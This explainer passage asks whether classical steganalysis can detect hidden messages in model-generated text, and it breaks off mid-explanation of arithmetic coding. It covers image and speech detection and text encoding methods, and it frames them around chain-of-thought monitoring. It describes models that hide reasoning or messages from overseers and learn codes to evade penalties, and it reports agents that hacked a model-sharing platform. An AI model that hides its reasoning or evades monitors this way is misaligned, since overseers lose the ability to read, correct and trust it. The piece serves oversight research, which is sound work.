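# Can classical steganalysis detect hidden messages in model-generated text?

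## What are steganography and steganalysis, and how does a language model produce text?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that onlookers have no reason to suspect it is there. Steganalysis is the practice of determining whether a given picture, recording or text contains a hidden message. Herodotus describes a message hidden on wooden tablets under a layer of wax. In 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian spies who, according to Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, had hidden their communications in the pixels of images on public websites. Text can also hide messages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for finding them.

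Encryption scrambles a message so that an interceptor cannot read it, but the scrambled message is conspicuous. Ross Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, gives the example of a soldier exchanging encrypted messages with a hostile government, which is incriminating even if nobody can decrypt them. A careful sender combines encryption with steganography by encrypting the message before hiding it, which also helps because well-encrypted bits look random. Watermarking is related to steganography, but a publisher marks a file to prove where it came from and need not mind if everyone knows the mark is there.

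### The prisoners' problem

Modern research takes its set-up from the "prisoners' problem", which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices, Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. A warden, whom later authors usually name Eve, lets them exchange letters on condition that she can read everything. If she finds a cipher or any sign of a hidden message, she ends the correspondence and they can no longer plan their escape. Simmons had a real case in mind. As Anderson explains, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out whether the other's equipment could secretly send more information than the treaty allowed.

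A cover text is a letter without a hidden message, and a stego text is a letter with one. The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is measured in bits. Eve uses a detector, or steganalyser, to tell cover texts from stego texts. She only needs to detect that a payload exists, not read it. Researchers assume that she knows everything about the method except a secret key that Alice and Bob share, so a scheme that depends on Eve not knowing the method does not count as secure.

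If Eve is a passive warden, she reads the letters and decides whether they contain a hidden message, which is steganalysis in the strict sense. An active warden also alters the letters to try to destroy any hidden message. Anderson recalls a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased.

### How a language model writes

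A language model produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process by running the model again on the longer text.

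Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and only three words can come next: "late" with probability 1/2, and "full" and "early" with probability 1/4 each. Over many runs of the program, about half the sentences will continue with "late", but any of the three words can appear in a single run. This randomness makes it possible to hide a message, because a reader who sees "full" cannot tell whether the program picked it at random or someone chose it deliberately.

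Operators usually adjust the distribution before drawing from it. The temperature setting divides the scores before the softmax step, and values below one favour the likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, "late" rises from 50 to 61 percent. The top-p setting keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover a chosen share of the probability. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of messages that models hide in their output, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for its two Llama models. A detector that compares word frequencies must account for these settings, since the same model produces different frequencies at different temperatures.

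Many current models write a long internal chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trains models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model generates the trace with the same sampling loop as any other text. Because each new token depends on the tokens before it, the model uses its own trace as it writes, and the trace could in principle be useful to the model in ways that a human reader would miss.

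### Why hidden messages in model text matter

People increasingly oversee AI systems by reading what the systems write. Britain's AI Security Institute noted in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one frontier model now typically monitors another by reviewing the other's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its monitoring of reasoning traces would likely have caught the activity if it had been running.

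Such monitoring assumes that a trace means roughly what it appears to mean. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which it may not. The model may write a justification for an answer it had already settled on. The tokens may support a computation that the words do not describe. Or the choice of words, their order or some statistical pattern may carry part of the reasoning in a way that an ordinary reader would not notice. This third case is steganography. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but that it had seen no evidence of steganography in it. How reassuring that is depends on whether the available tests would have detected any.

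Outsiders often lack the original text they would need to run their own tests. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI vendors offer for oversight, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models return only summaries of their reasoning, while Google shows full traces in its console but not through its API. A summary replaces the original wording, so any pattern in that wording is lost.

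### Three routes into the text

Model-generated text can contain a hidden message because an algorithm steered the sampling, someone asked the model to hide it, or training taught the model a code. The resulting texts may look alike, but the evidence of a hidden message is in a different place in each case.

Generative steganography hides a message by steering a language model's sampling. The model computes its next-token distribution, and an outside program uses the payload's bits, instead of chance, to choose the next token. In the standard arrangement, Bob has the same model, prompt and key, so he can recompute each distribution and read the bits back. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026), a recent example, applies a fixed encoding rule to the next-token probabilities. Because the outside program does the hiding, the model's instructions contain nothing about a secret, and the text may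 read perfectly well. Over many tokens, though, the choices may deviate statistically from ordinary sampling, and a detector could look for that deviation.

Prompted steganography needs no access to the probabilities. Someone asks the model to hide a message, and the model does so through its own choice of words. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* tested six models on eight encoding rules. One rule encodes four bits by choosing between two words at each of four set positions in the text. Because the model has to follow the rule and still make sense, its text may contain odd phrasing or a regularity that ordinary prose lacks. An overseer who sees the whole record, not just the finished text, can also look for the instruction, in the prompt or in a message from another model, and for the encoding itself, which the model may work out openly in its reasoning trace.

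A model may learn a code without being instructed to. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, distinguish codes that researchers instil on purpose, by prompting or by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), from codes that arise when a model trains against an overseer that penalises certain content. Such a model scores well if it changes how the content looks but keeps its benefit. It may use the code to pass messages to another model, or to encode reasoning that it can use but that a reader of the trace cannot understand. Because the code is stored in the model's parameters, investigators can look for evidence of it in the model itself, in the changes that training made to it, and in the effects of its text. If a passage helps one agent solve a problem but does not help an equally able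 agent, it may contain something that only the first agent can decode.

Classical steganalysis examines only the carrier. This suits steered sampling, where a warden who intercepts a message often has only the text. But when a model hides the message itself, examining only the carrier leaves much of the possible evidence unused.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur throughout the subject. Entropy measures how uncertain a draw from a distribution is. For a distribution P it is

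H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. For the train sentence this gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The figure has a simple reading in coin flips. Flip once, and on heads write "late"; on tails flip again to choose between "full" and "early". On average that takes one and a half flips. If Alice replaces the flips with the bits of an encrypted message, each such token carries 1.5 bits on average and the word frequencies stay exactly as they were.

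The entropy of the model's distribution limits how many hidden bits a sampled token can carry, on average, without changing that distribution. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the limit is close to zero. For example, a distribution that gives 97 percent to one token and 1 percent to each of three others has an entropy of only 0.24 bits. The embedding rate is the payload divided by the number of tokens, so a 128-bit key hidden in a 400-token answer has a rate of 0.32 bits per token.

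KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Christian Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, used it, under its other name of relative entropy, to treat the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations of the same letter. With C for the distribution of cover text and S for that of stego text,

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)].

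Take a position where the model gives "late" a probability of 3/4 and "full" 1/4. The entropy is 0.81 bits, but an impatient Alice forces a whole bit into it: "late" for 0, "full" for 1. Encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so in her text each word now appears half the time. The divergence is 3/4 × log₂ 1.5 + 1/4 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. (Computed in the other direction it comes to 0.21, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense.)

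This number is the average rate at which Eve gathers evidence. If she knows both distributions, her best test uses the ratio of the observed text's probability under C to its probability under S. The logarithm of that ratio grows, on average, by the KL divergence for every word of genuine cover text. One word gives her very little evidence, but a hundred independent choices like this one give her about 19 bits, a ratio of roughly half a million to one. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test on the text can beat guessing. Cachin named this condition perfect security.

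The calculation assumes that Eve knows the distribution of clean text. In practice she must estimate it from samples or obtain it from the model. Anwar and colleagues consider this circular for reasoning traces, because collecting clean traces requires already knowing which traces are clean.

### How to score a detector

Most practical detectors give each text a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is an alarm on a cover text, and a missed detection is a stego text that raises no alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed detections.

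Suppose a researcher runs a detector on 1,000 cover texts and 1,000 stego texts. It flags 100 of the covers and 800 of the stego texts, so the false positive rate is 10 percent and the miss rate is 20 percent. Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, is 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent on a balanced set like this one.

Balanced sets are convenient for comparing detectors but misleading about how well they work in practice. If one text in a thousand carries a hidden message, the same detector applied to a million texts will catch 800 of the 1,000 stego texts and raise 99,900 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Cachin remarked that false accusations usually receive less attention than misses. For anyone who monitors a model's entire output, false alarms may well determine whether a detector is usable.

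AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random stego text scores higher than a random cover text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three stego texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three cover texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the stego text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.78. AUC does not depend on how common stego texts are, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore catch very different shares of stego texts at a false positive rate of one in ten thousand.

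## How does steganalysis find hidden data in images and audio?

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. Nobody can see the difference between a brightness of 100 and one of 101, so a sender can make thousands of changes of that size without altering how the picture looks. But the changes do alter the picture's statistics, and image steganalysis began by counting pixels to detect them.

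### Least-significant-bit replacement

A computer stores 100 as 01100100 and 101 as 01100101. The last digit is called the least significant bit, or LSB, because changing it shifts the brightness by only one level. In LSB replacement, Alice goes through the pixels in an order she and Bob have agreed on and overwrites each last bit with the next bit of her payload. Bob reads the last bits back in the same order. About half of the pixels already end in the right bit by chance, so a payload of one bit per pixel changes only the other half.

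Replacement can change a brightness value from 100 to 101 or back, but never from 100 to 99 or from 101 to 102. The brightness values therefore form fixed pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 254 and 255), and embedding can only change a pixel's value to the other value in its pair. Both classic attacks exploit this restriction.

### The chi-square attack

Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, compared the two counts within each pair. Suppose a clean photograph has 140 pixels of brightness 100 and 60 of brightness 101. If Alice hides an encrypted payload in all 200 pixels, each one is equally likely to end up at 100 or 101, so the expected count for each value is 100.

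If she uses only a fraction q of the pixels, half of those she uses change value. Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*, gives the general formula, which for the first count comes to

(1 − q/2) × 140 + (q/2) × 60 = 140 − 40q.

The second count rises to 60 + 40q. With half the pixels in use, Eve should find about 120 and 80.

To run the test, Eve counts the pixels at each brightness and averages the two counts in each pair. Embedding leaves the pair's total at 200, so she can get the average of 100 from the suspect image alone. For each brightness, she squares the difference between the count and the average, divides by the average, and adds up the results over the whole image. The clean pair contributes 2 × 40²/100 = 32. After full embedding, only chance fluctuations remain, and the pair contributes about 1. Eve then uses the chi-square distribution to find how likely a total at least this large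 would be if the last bit of every pixel were random. If the probability is practically zero, the pairs are too uneven for a full payload and the image passes. Otherwise she raises the alarm, so a small total is the suspicious result, which is unusual for a statistical test.

The attack works well when Alice fills the image from the top, because q is 1 in the top rows and Eve can test them separately. It does much worse when Alice scatters a short message. At q = 0.1 the expected counts are 136 and 64, which contribute about 26 instead of 32, and Eve cannot know that the pair started at 32. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, noted that the test detects scattered messages only when their length approaches the number of pixels.

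### RS analysis

Fridrich, Goljan and Du's own method, RS analysis, also uses the positions of the pixels. Eve measures the roughness of a small group of neighbouring pixels by adding up the differences between adjacent values, then changes some of the pixels by one level and measures again. She does this with two kinds of flip. The ordinary flip swaps values within the embedding pairs, such as 100 with 101, and the shifted flip swaps values across them, such as 99 with 100 and 101 with 102. RS stands for "regular", a group that gets rougher after a flip, and "singular", one that gets smoother.

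Three neighbouring pixels in a smooth patch of sky might all have the value 100. An ordinary flip changes the middle pixel to 101, and a shifted flip changes it to 99. Both make the group rougher, and a group that becomes rougher when flipped is called regular. In clean photographs, the two flips should produce about the same number of regular groups, because natural images have no bias toward the pair 100 and 101 over the pair 99 and 100.

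If Alice puts a random bit into each of the three pixels, the group becomes one of eight equally likely patterns of 100s and 101s. The ordinary flip makes two of the eight rougher and two smoother and leaves four the same, so regular and singular groups balance. The shifted flip makes all eight rougher. For example, 100, 101, 100 turns into 100, 102, 100. Embedding therefore removes the surplus of regular groups under the ordinary flip and increases it under the shifted flip, and Eve can measure the gap between the two.

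The size of the gap also reveals the length of the message. Let *a* be the share of regular groups minus the share of singular groups under the ordinary flip, and *b* the same difference under the shifted flip. Eve then flips every last bit in the suspect image and measures both again, which gives *a′* and *b′*. She solves

2(a′ + a)x² + (b − b′ − a′ − 3a)x + a − b = 0,

takes the root closer to zero, and estimates the share of pixels carrying payload as x/(x − ½). In a clean image *a* and *b* are roughly equal, so x is near zero and so is the estimate.

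On 331 clean greyscale JPEG images, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of the pixels. In one colour photograph a short message had flipped 2.44 percent of the last bits in the red channel, and the method estimated 2.41. It did worse on a scanned photograph, where it "found" about 2.5 percent of flipped pixels before anyone had hidden anything. For good-quality images Fridrich and colleagues put the safe limit at about 0.005 bits per pixel. In a 250 by 350 image that leaves room for some 55 characters. (The limit is not a constant: under the square root law, the safe rate falls as images get larger.)

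### Noise residuals and rich models

Senders responded by giving up the fixed pairs. If a pixel ends in the wrong bit, the newer methods move it up or down by one at random, so 100 may become 99 or 101 and RS analysis loses its asymmetry. They also choose their pixels with care. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, describe the usual framework, in which a cost function assigns each pixel a price for changing it, low in foliage or gravel and high in clear sky. An algorithm then fits the payload in at the lowest total price. In the simplest version it changes a pixel of price ε with probability

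e^(−λε) / (1 + e^(−λε)),

where λ is set so that the changes carry the whole payload. With λ = 2, a pixel of price 1 has a 12 percent chance of changing and a pixel of price 3 only a 0.25 percent chance. WOW, HILL and S-UNIWARD are three common cost functions of this kind.

Counting brightness values does little to detect such methods, because the picture's content hides the changes. Detectors therefore remove the content first. They predict each pixel from its neighbours and keep only the prediction error, called the noise residual. If three pixels in a row read 118, 120 and 122, averaging the outer two predicts the middle one exactly and the residual is 0. Adding 1 to the middle pixel makes the residual 1. That change is tiny compared with the range of brightness values but large compared with the typical residual. Senders use the same idea. HILL applies a similar filter to find places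 where prediction fails and changes are harder to detect.

One filter catches only some of the traces. In 2012 Fridrich and Jan Kodovský published the rich model, which applies dozens of filters that each predict pixels differently. For each filter, it rounds the residuals to a few values, typically the five integers from −2 to 2, and counts how often each run of four neighbouring residuals occurs. Five values give 625 possible runs. The model merges runs that are mirror images of each other and describes an image with 34,671 numbers in total.

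That is more features than most training sets have images, so a conventional classifier would be slow to train and prone to learning chance patterns. The ensemble classifier avoids this by training many simple linear classifiers, each on a random selection of the features, and combining their decisions by vote. The Binghamton University group that developed it argued that reliable detection of modern methods seems to need both very detailed models and large training sets, and the ensemble made it practical to use the two together. Rich models still misclassified about 20 percent of images in tests against S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel on BOSSbase, the standard photograph collection.

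### Neural detectors

A neural network can learn the filters instead of having a researcher design them. The best-known example is SRNet, from *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019). Networks that recognise objects usually start averaging neighbouring values early on, which helps with recognition but erases changes of a single brightness level. SRNet's first layers avoid this by keeping the full resolution. *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an independent reimplementation, reached 89.43 percent accuracy for S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel, compared with the 89.77 percent it reports for the original. Both error rates are about half the rich model's.

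Wu and Wang showed more recently how much this depends on payload. They trained SRNet on BOSSbase images reduced to 256 by 256 pixels and reported the average of the false positive and miss rates at the best threshold, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Hiding method | 0.1 bits per pixel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 26.4% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 10.5% |
| S-UNIWARD | 32.5% | 21.7% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
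| HILL | 34.5% | 26.0% | 20.6% | 15.7% |

At 0.1 bits per pixel, an image of this size carries roughly 800 characters, and the detector gets about a third of cases wrong for two of the three methods. Wu and Wang also had GPT-4o write improved cost functions. Even with SRNet retrained on the results, its error at 0.4 bits per pixel rose from 10.5 to 13.9 percent for the WOW variant and by about one percentage point for the other two.

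Recent papers report much higher figures, usually because the payload is much larger. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on twelve neural hiding methods, seven of which conceal an entire picture inside another. It scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of stego images caught. For hidden pictures in the ALASKA#2 photograph collection, the best network averaged 0.997 and the rich model 0.796. The same network scored 0.999 against the hiding method whose images looked most like the originals. When the payload was text, the rich model averaged only 0.581, which is below the 0.67 that a detector would score on a balanced test set by flagging every image.

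The rich model's poor results may be partly due to the set-up. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) used the same kind of features with a different classifier and detected all but one of the picture-hiding schemes it tested with over 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the remaining scheme was 80 percent. SRNet also did poorly in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, scoring below 0.5 against four of the twelve methods on at least one of the two photograph collections. Their detectors trained for half an hour at most, so these scores are weak evidence about the architecture itself.

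### Hidden data in speech

Audio detectors work in the same way. Internet telephony compresses speech by replacing short stretches of sound with index numbers from a shared codebook of typical sounds. A hiding method called CNV-QIM splits the codebook into two halves, and each message bit determines which half the encoder may use. Similar entries are placed in opposite halves, so the listener still hears a near match. But successive sounds in speech depend on one another, so restricting the encoder's choices disturbs the usual sequence of index numbers.

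*Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025) trained a network to detect such disturbances in ten-second recordings. The network was 95.17 percent accurate when the sender used 20 percent of the available positions and 99.68 percent accurate at 40 percent. Accuracy also depends on the hiding method. In *Efficient Streaming Voice Steganalysis in Challenging Detection Scenarios* (2024), when senders used 10 percent of the positions, a detector was 79 percent accurate on CNV-QIM but only 62 percent accurate on PMS, another hiding method.

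### Cover-source mismatch

In nearly all of these experiments, the training and test images came from the same collection. Investigators can rarely get training images from the same source as the images they are checking, and a detector trained on one source of covers can fail badly on another. Researchers call this problem cover-source mismatch.

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, isolated the effect by taking raw photographs from a single camera model and processing them in 243 ways. Two of the resulting sources differed only in how strongly the software had removed noise. The hiding method and the payload of 1.5 bits per pixel were the same throughout, and so was the type of detector, a linear classifier. These are the error rates:

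| Training images | Tested without denoising | Tested with maximum denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Maximum denoising | 48% | 0.18% |

The denoised images are easier to classify, and a detector trained on them makes almost no errors. A detector trained on the other source gets 77 percent of them wrong, much worse than guessing at random. Researchers call the difference between the two error rates, here almost 77 percentage points, the "regret" of training on the wrong source.

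Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, explain that a camera sensor's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but processing makes it correlated between neighbouring pixels. Denoising makes the residuals of neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, while sharpening makes them move in opposite directions. A detector looks for a payload in these same faint residuals, so it can easily confuse the effects of processing with those of a payload.

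Adding variety to the training set only partly solves the problem. In the 2022 study, a strong neural detector made errors on 24 percent of photographs from the website Flickr when it had trained on Flickr images. The error rate was 19 percentage points higher when it trained on 64,000 images from ALASKA, a collection that spans 479 cameras, and 10 points higher when it trained on only 11,000 images with processing chosen to cover as many cases as possible. The method in the 2026 paper instead learns a filter that imitates the suspect images' processing and applies it to raw photographs to create matching training covers. This needs a few hundred suspect images but no labels, since the correlations between residuals largely survive embedding. It also assumes that the investigator knows the hiding method and that all the suspect images were processed the same way.

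Changing the hiding method can hurt detection just as much. Sun and colleagues found that a network that scored 0.98 on the method it was trained on scored 0.06 or less on three others, meaning it labeled almost all of their stego images clean. In one case, the same type of network fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the photographs changed but the hiding method stayed the same. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) likewise found that leading detectors performed at chance level when training and test data came from different collections.

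### What carries over to sampled text

These methods were built for a cover that existed before the message. Alice starts with a photograph and alters it slightly to hide her message, and RS analysis estimates how far the image has moved from its unaltered state. When she hides a message in model-generated text, the payload helps pick the words as the model generates them, so there is no original for Eve to reconstruct.

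Detectors have had mixed results with images generated to carry hidden data. *Style as Cover* (2026) hides a picture in a generated, stylised image, and two neural detectors were only 51.0 and 51.5 percent accurate. But in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, another method that generates images from scratch was among the easiest to detect. The benchmark compared that method's output with real photographs, so the detectors may only have learned to recognise generated images. Whether generation protects a sender depends on what the clean alternative looks like, and for a language model the clean alternative is also generated.

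Image steganalysis also relies on the changes that embedding makes to an image's statistics. Least-significant-bit (LSB) replacement always changes them, because it replaces the last bits of a photograph, which are not quite random, with random payload bits. In sampled text, as the train example showed, Alice can avoid changing the statistics by hiding no more bits than the entropy allows and encoding them carefully.

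Residuals depend on neighbouring samples predicting one another, and earlier words in a text also provide a lot of information about the next one. But a pixel's neighbours predict a number, so a value one level off is a small, measurable error. A language model instead predicts a probability for each possible next word. If it gives "early" a probability of 1/4 and "early" appears, that isn't an error, and "early" isn't one step away from "late" in the way that one pixel value is from the next. Eve can add up how improbable the word choices were over a long text, but she cannot subtract a prediction from a word to get a residual.

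The last requirement is clean examples from the same source. For images, a modest number may be enough. *StegGNN* (2026) found that SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of clean and stego images to exceed 95 percent accuracy against its hiding method. Sampled text offers no such pairs, because no clean version of the same text ever existed. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the sampling settings can still generate as much clean text as they like, which most image investigators cannot do. Without the prompt or the temperature, they also face a cover-source mismatch. If training may have taught the model itself to hide information, fresh samples may not be clean either, a circularity that Anwar and colleagues pointed out.

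## How is a message hidden in the words a model samples?

Until about 2017, people usually hid messages in text by editing existing text. In their August 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues count the move from editing text to generating it among the main changes in the field, and date it mostly to two papers from 2019. They list 95 papers on generative methods, 36 of them from 2025 or later. Generated text can hold far more hidden information than edited text, but the early generative methods distorted the model's word frequencies, and a detector can measure that distortion.

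### Editing an existing text

In *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution*, Chang and Clark (2014) explain synonym substitution with the sentence "I like biscuits with a cup of tea". Alice and Bob agree to sort synonyms alphabetically and number them, so "biscuits" stands for 0 and "cookies" for 1. To send a 1, Alice replaces "biscuits" with "cookies". Bob looks up "cookies" in the same dictionary, finds the same pair and reads off the 1 without needing to see the original sentence.

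Few words can be used this way. Many have several senses with different synonyms, and Bob cannot tell which list Alice used. T-Lex, a system that Keith Winstein built in the late 1990s, avoids the problem by swapping only words that are synonyms in all their senses. According to Chang and Clark, that leaves 30 percent of WordNet, a widely used electronic dictionary. Context rules out more swaps. "Wed" can replace "marry" in "The minister will marry us on Sunday", but "splice", which WordNet also lists as a synonym, cannot. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015), in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, put the capacity of T-Lex at about 0.1 bits per sentence and that of most other editing methods at about one bit, so hiding a 128-bit key with one of those other methods would take about 128 sentences.

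Swapping synonyms also changes how often words occur. In one of Chang and Clark's examples, "project" has a probability of 0.69 and its synonyms "task", "labor" and "undertaking" have 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01. If Alice gives each of the four words a two-bit code, an encrypted payload makes each appear a quarter of the time, so "undertaking" appears 25 times as often as expected.

Detectors can pick up such changes. *Steganalysis of synonym-substitution based natural language watermarking* (2009) scored how well each word suited its context and reached 90 percent accuracy. Wilson and colleagues tested detection on a harder target, their own system CoverTweet, which generates paraphrases of a tweet and lets a human operator choose the most fluent one that carries the right bits. In an earlier study, human judges could not tell its tweets from genuine ones. A statistical detector did little better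 on single tweets with one hidden bit each, with an AUC of 0.509. But when the detector combined evidence from 100 tweets by the same user, each carrying four bits, its error rate fell to 21 percent. Detection was easier without the human operator. At one bit per tweet, the AUC rose from 0.551 for single tweets to 0.963 for batches of 100.

### Fixed blocks of tokens

In 2014, Chang and Clark thought language technology could not yet generate meaningful text from scratch with a message hidden in it. Earlier attempts had used hand-built grammars and tended to produce nonsense. In *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (2017), Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki used an LSTM, a type of neural network that was then the leading tool for generating text.

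Fang and colleagues divide the vocabulary at random into bins of equal size, and each bin stands for a block of bits. With four bins, each word carries two bits. At each step, the network picks the most probable word in the required bin. In their example, bin 00 contains "am", bin 01 contains "attaching", bin 10 contains "I" and "an", and bin 11 contains "NDA", so the payload 10 00 01 10 11 can produce "I am attaching an NDA". The recipient needs only the table of bins to read the message, because every word belongs to exactly one bin.

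At two bits per word, the method hides about 32 bits in an average tweet, compared with 2.8 bits for the best editing system on Twitter at the time. The text gets worse as the payload grows. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 135 without a payload to 191 at one bit per word, 381 at two and 833 at three. Fang and colleagues also tried adding the ten most common tokens to every bin as filler that carries no payload. This lowered perplexity from 833 to 477 but cut capacity from 3 bits per word to 1.53.

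This method assigns words to bins without regard to how likely they are. Suppose that after "The train was" a model gives "late" a probability of 0.7, "full" 0.2 and "early" 0.1. A two-bin table puts "late" and "full" in the bin for 0 and "early" in the bin for 1. Encrypted bits are 1 half the time, so the program picks "early" half the time instead of a tenth of the time. Even if the program samples within each bin according to the model's probabilities, the KL divergence of cover from stego is 0.53 bits for this one word.

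Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, derived the general formula for this version of the method. With blocks of *k* bits, the divergence at each token is

*k* − H(B),

where H(B) is the entropy of the bins' total probabilities. It vanishes only if every bin happens to hold the same share of the probability. Dai and Cai tested how often that is roughly true, using 2,000 next-token distributions from the smallest version of GPT-2 and a random division into eight bins. The divergence averaged 0.7 bits per token, and at a good number of positions it came close to the maximum of 3.

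### Huffman coding

A better code gives likely words short bit strings and unlikely words long ones. David Huffman published a procedure for building such a code in 1952, to compress data. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2018) applied it to text from a Markov model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. In 2019 Yang and other colleagues published *RNN-Stega*, which does the same with a recurrent neural network. At each step the program ranks the possible next words, keeps the most likely ones and builds a new code for them.

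In an example with four words, "late" has probability 0.5, "full" has 0.25, and "early" and "empty" have 0.125 each. Huffman's procedure repeatedly joins the two least likely items and adds their probabilities. It first joins "early" and "empty" into a pair with a probability of 0.25, then joins that pair with "full" to make 0.5, and finally adds "late". Each join is a fork in a tree, with one branch labelled 0 and the other 1. Reading the labels from the top of the tree down to each word gives the codes 0 for "late", 10 for "full", 110 for "early" and 111 for "empty".

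To choose a word, the program follows the payload's bits down the tree until it reaches a word. Half of all random payloads start with 0, so "late" appears half the time. A quarter start with 10, and an eighth each with 110 and 111. The words therefore appear with exactly the model's probabilities, and each carries 1.75 bits on average, which equals the entropy of the model's distribution.

This works because all four probabilities are powers of one half. A word whose code is *r* bits long always appears with probability 1/2^*r*, whatever probability the model gave it. With "late" at 0.7, "full" at 0.2 and "early" at 0.1, the codes are 0, 10 and 11:

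| Word | Cover probability C | Code | Stego probability S | C × log₂(C/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3398 |
| full | 0.2 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.0644 |
| early | 0.1 | 11 | 0.25 | −0.1322 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of cover from stego of about 0.143 bits per token. In return, Alice's words carry 1.5 bits each on average, more than the 1.16 bits of entropy in the model's distribution. As a result, "late" appears too rarely and "early" too often, and the evidence accumulates over a long text.

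The divergence is larger when the model is nearly certain. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, give the example of a sentence about contaminated water that has reached the word "Escherichia". The model assigns "coli" a probability of 99.5 percent, and a Huffman code over the four most likely words cuts this to 50 percent. The divergence at that token is about 0.95 bits, close to Huffman coding's upper limit of 1. Such positions are common in ordinary prose. Dai and Cai found that GPT-2's distribution has an entropy of 11.2 bits after "I like your", but only 0.43 bits after "It is on top", where "of" is overwhelmingly likely. Over their 2,000 distributions, the divergence for Huffman coding averaged 0.12 bits per token, about a sixth of the average for bins. The divergence was close to zero at many positions, but close to 1 bit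 at a second group.

A detector with access to the model could focus on that second group by finding every position where the model gives one word a probability above, say, 95 percent, and counting how often that word appears there. It appears more than 95 percent of the time in clean text from the model, but about half the time in Huffman-coded text.

Dai and Cai's remedy is to hide nothing at such positions. Their program, patient-Huffman, compares the Huffman probabilities with the model's at every step. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it samples a word in the ordinary way and repeats the comparison at the next step. Bob makes the same comparison, so he knows which words to skip. This reduces the distortion, but fewer words carry a payload.

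### Arithmetic coding

Huffman coding distorts the word frequencies because each word must encode a whole number of payload bits. Arithmetic coding, another compression method, avoids this by treating the entire payload as a single number. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) combined arithmetic coding with GPT-2.

Alice writes her encrypted bits after a binary point, so a payload starting 110110 becomes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32, or 0.84375, plus a little more from the later bits. She then divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities. "Late" covers 0 to 0.7, "full" covers 0.7 to 0.9, and "early" covers the rest. Her number falls between 0.7 and 0.9, so the next word is "full".

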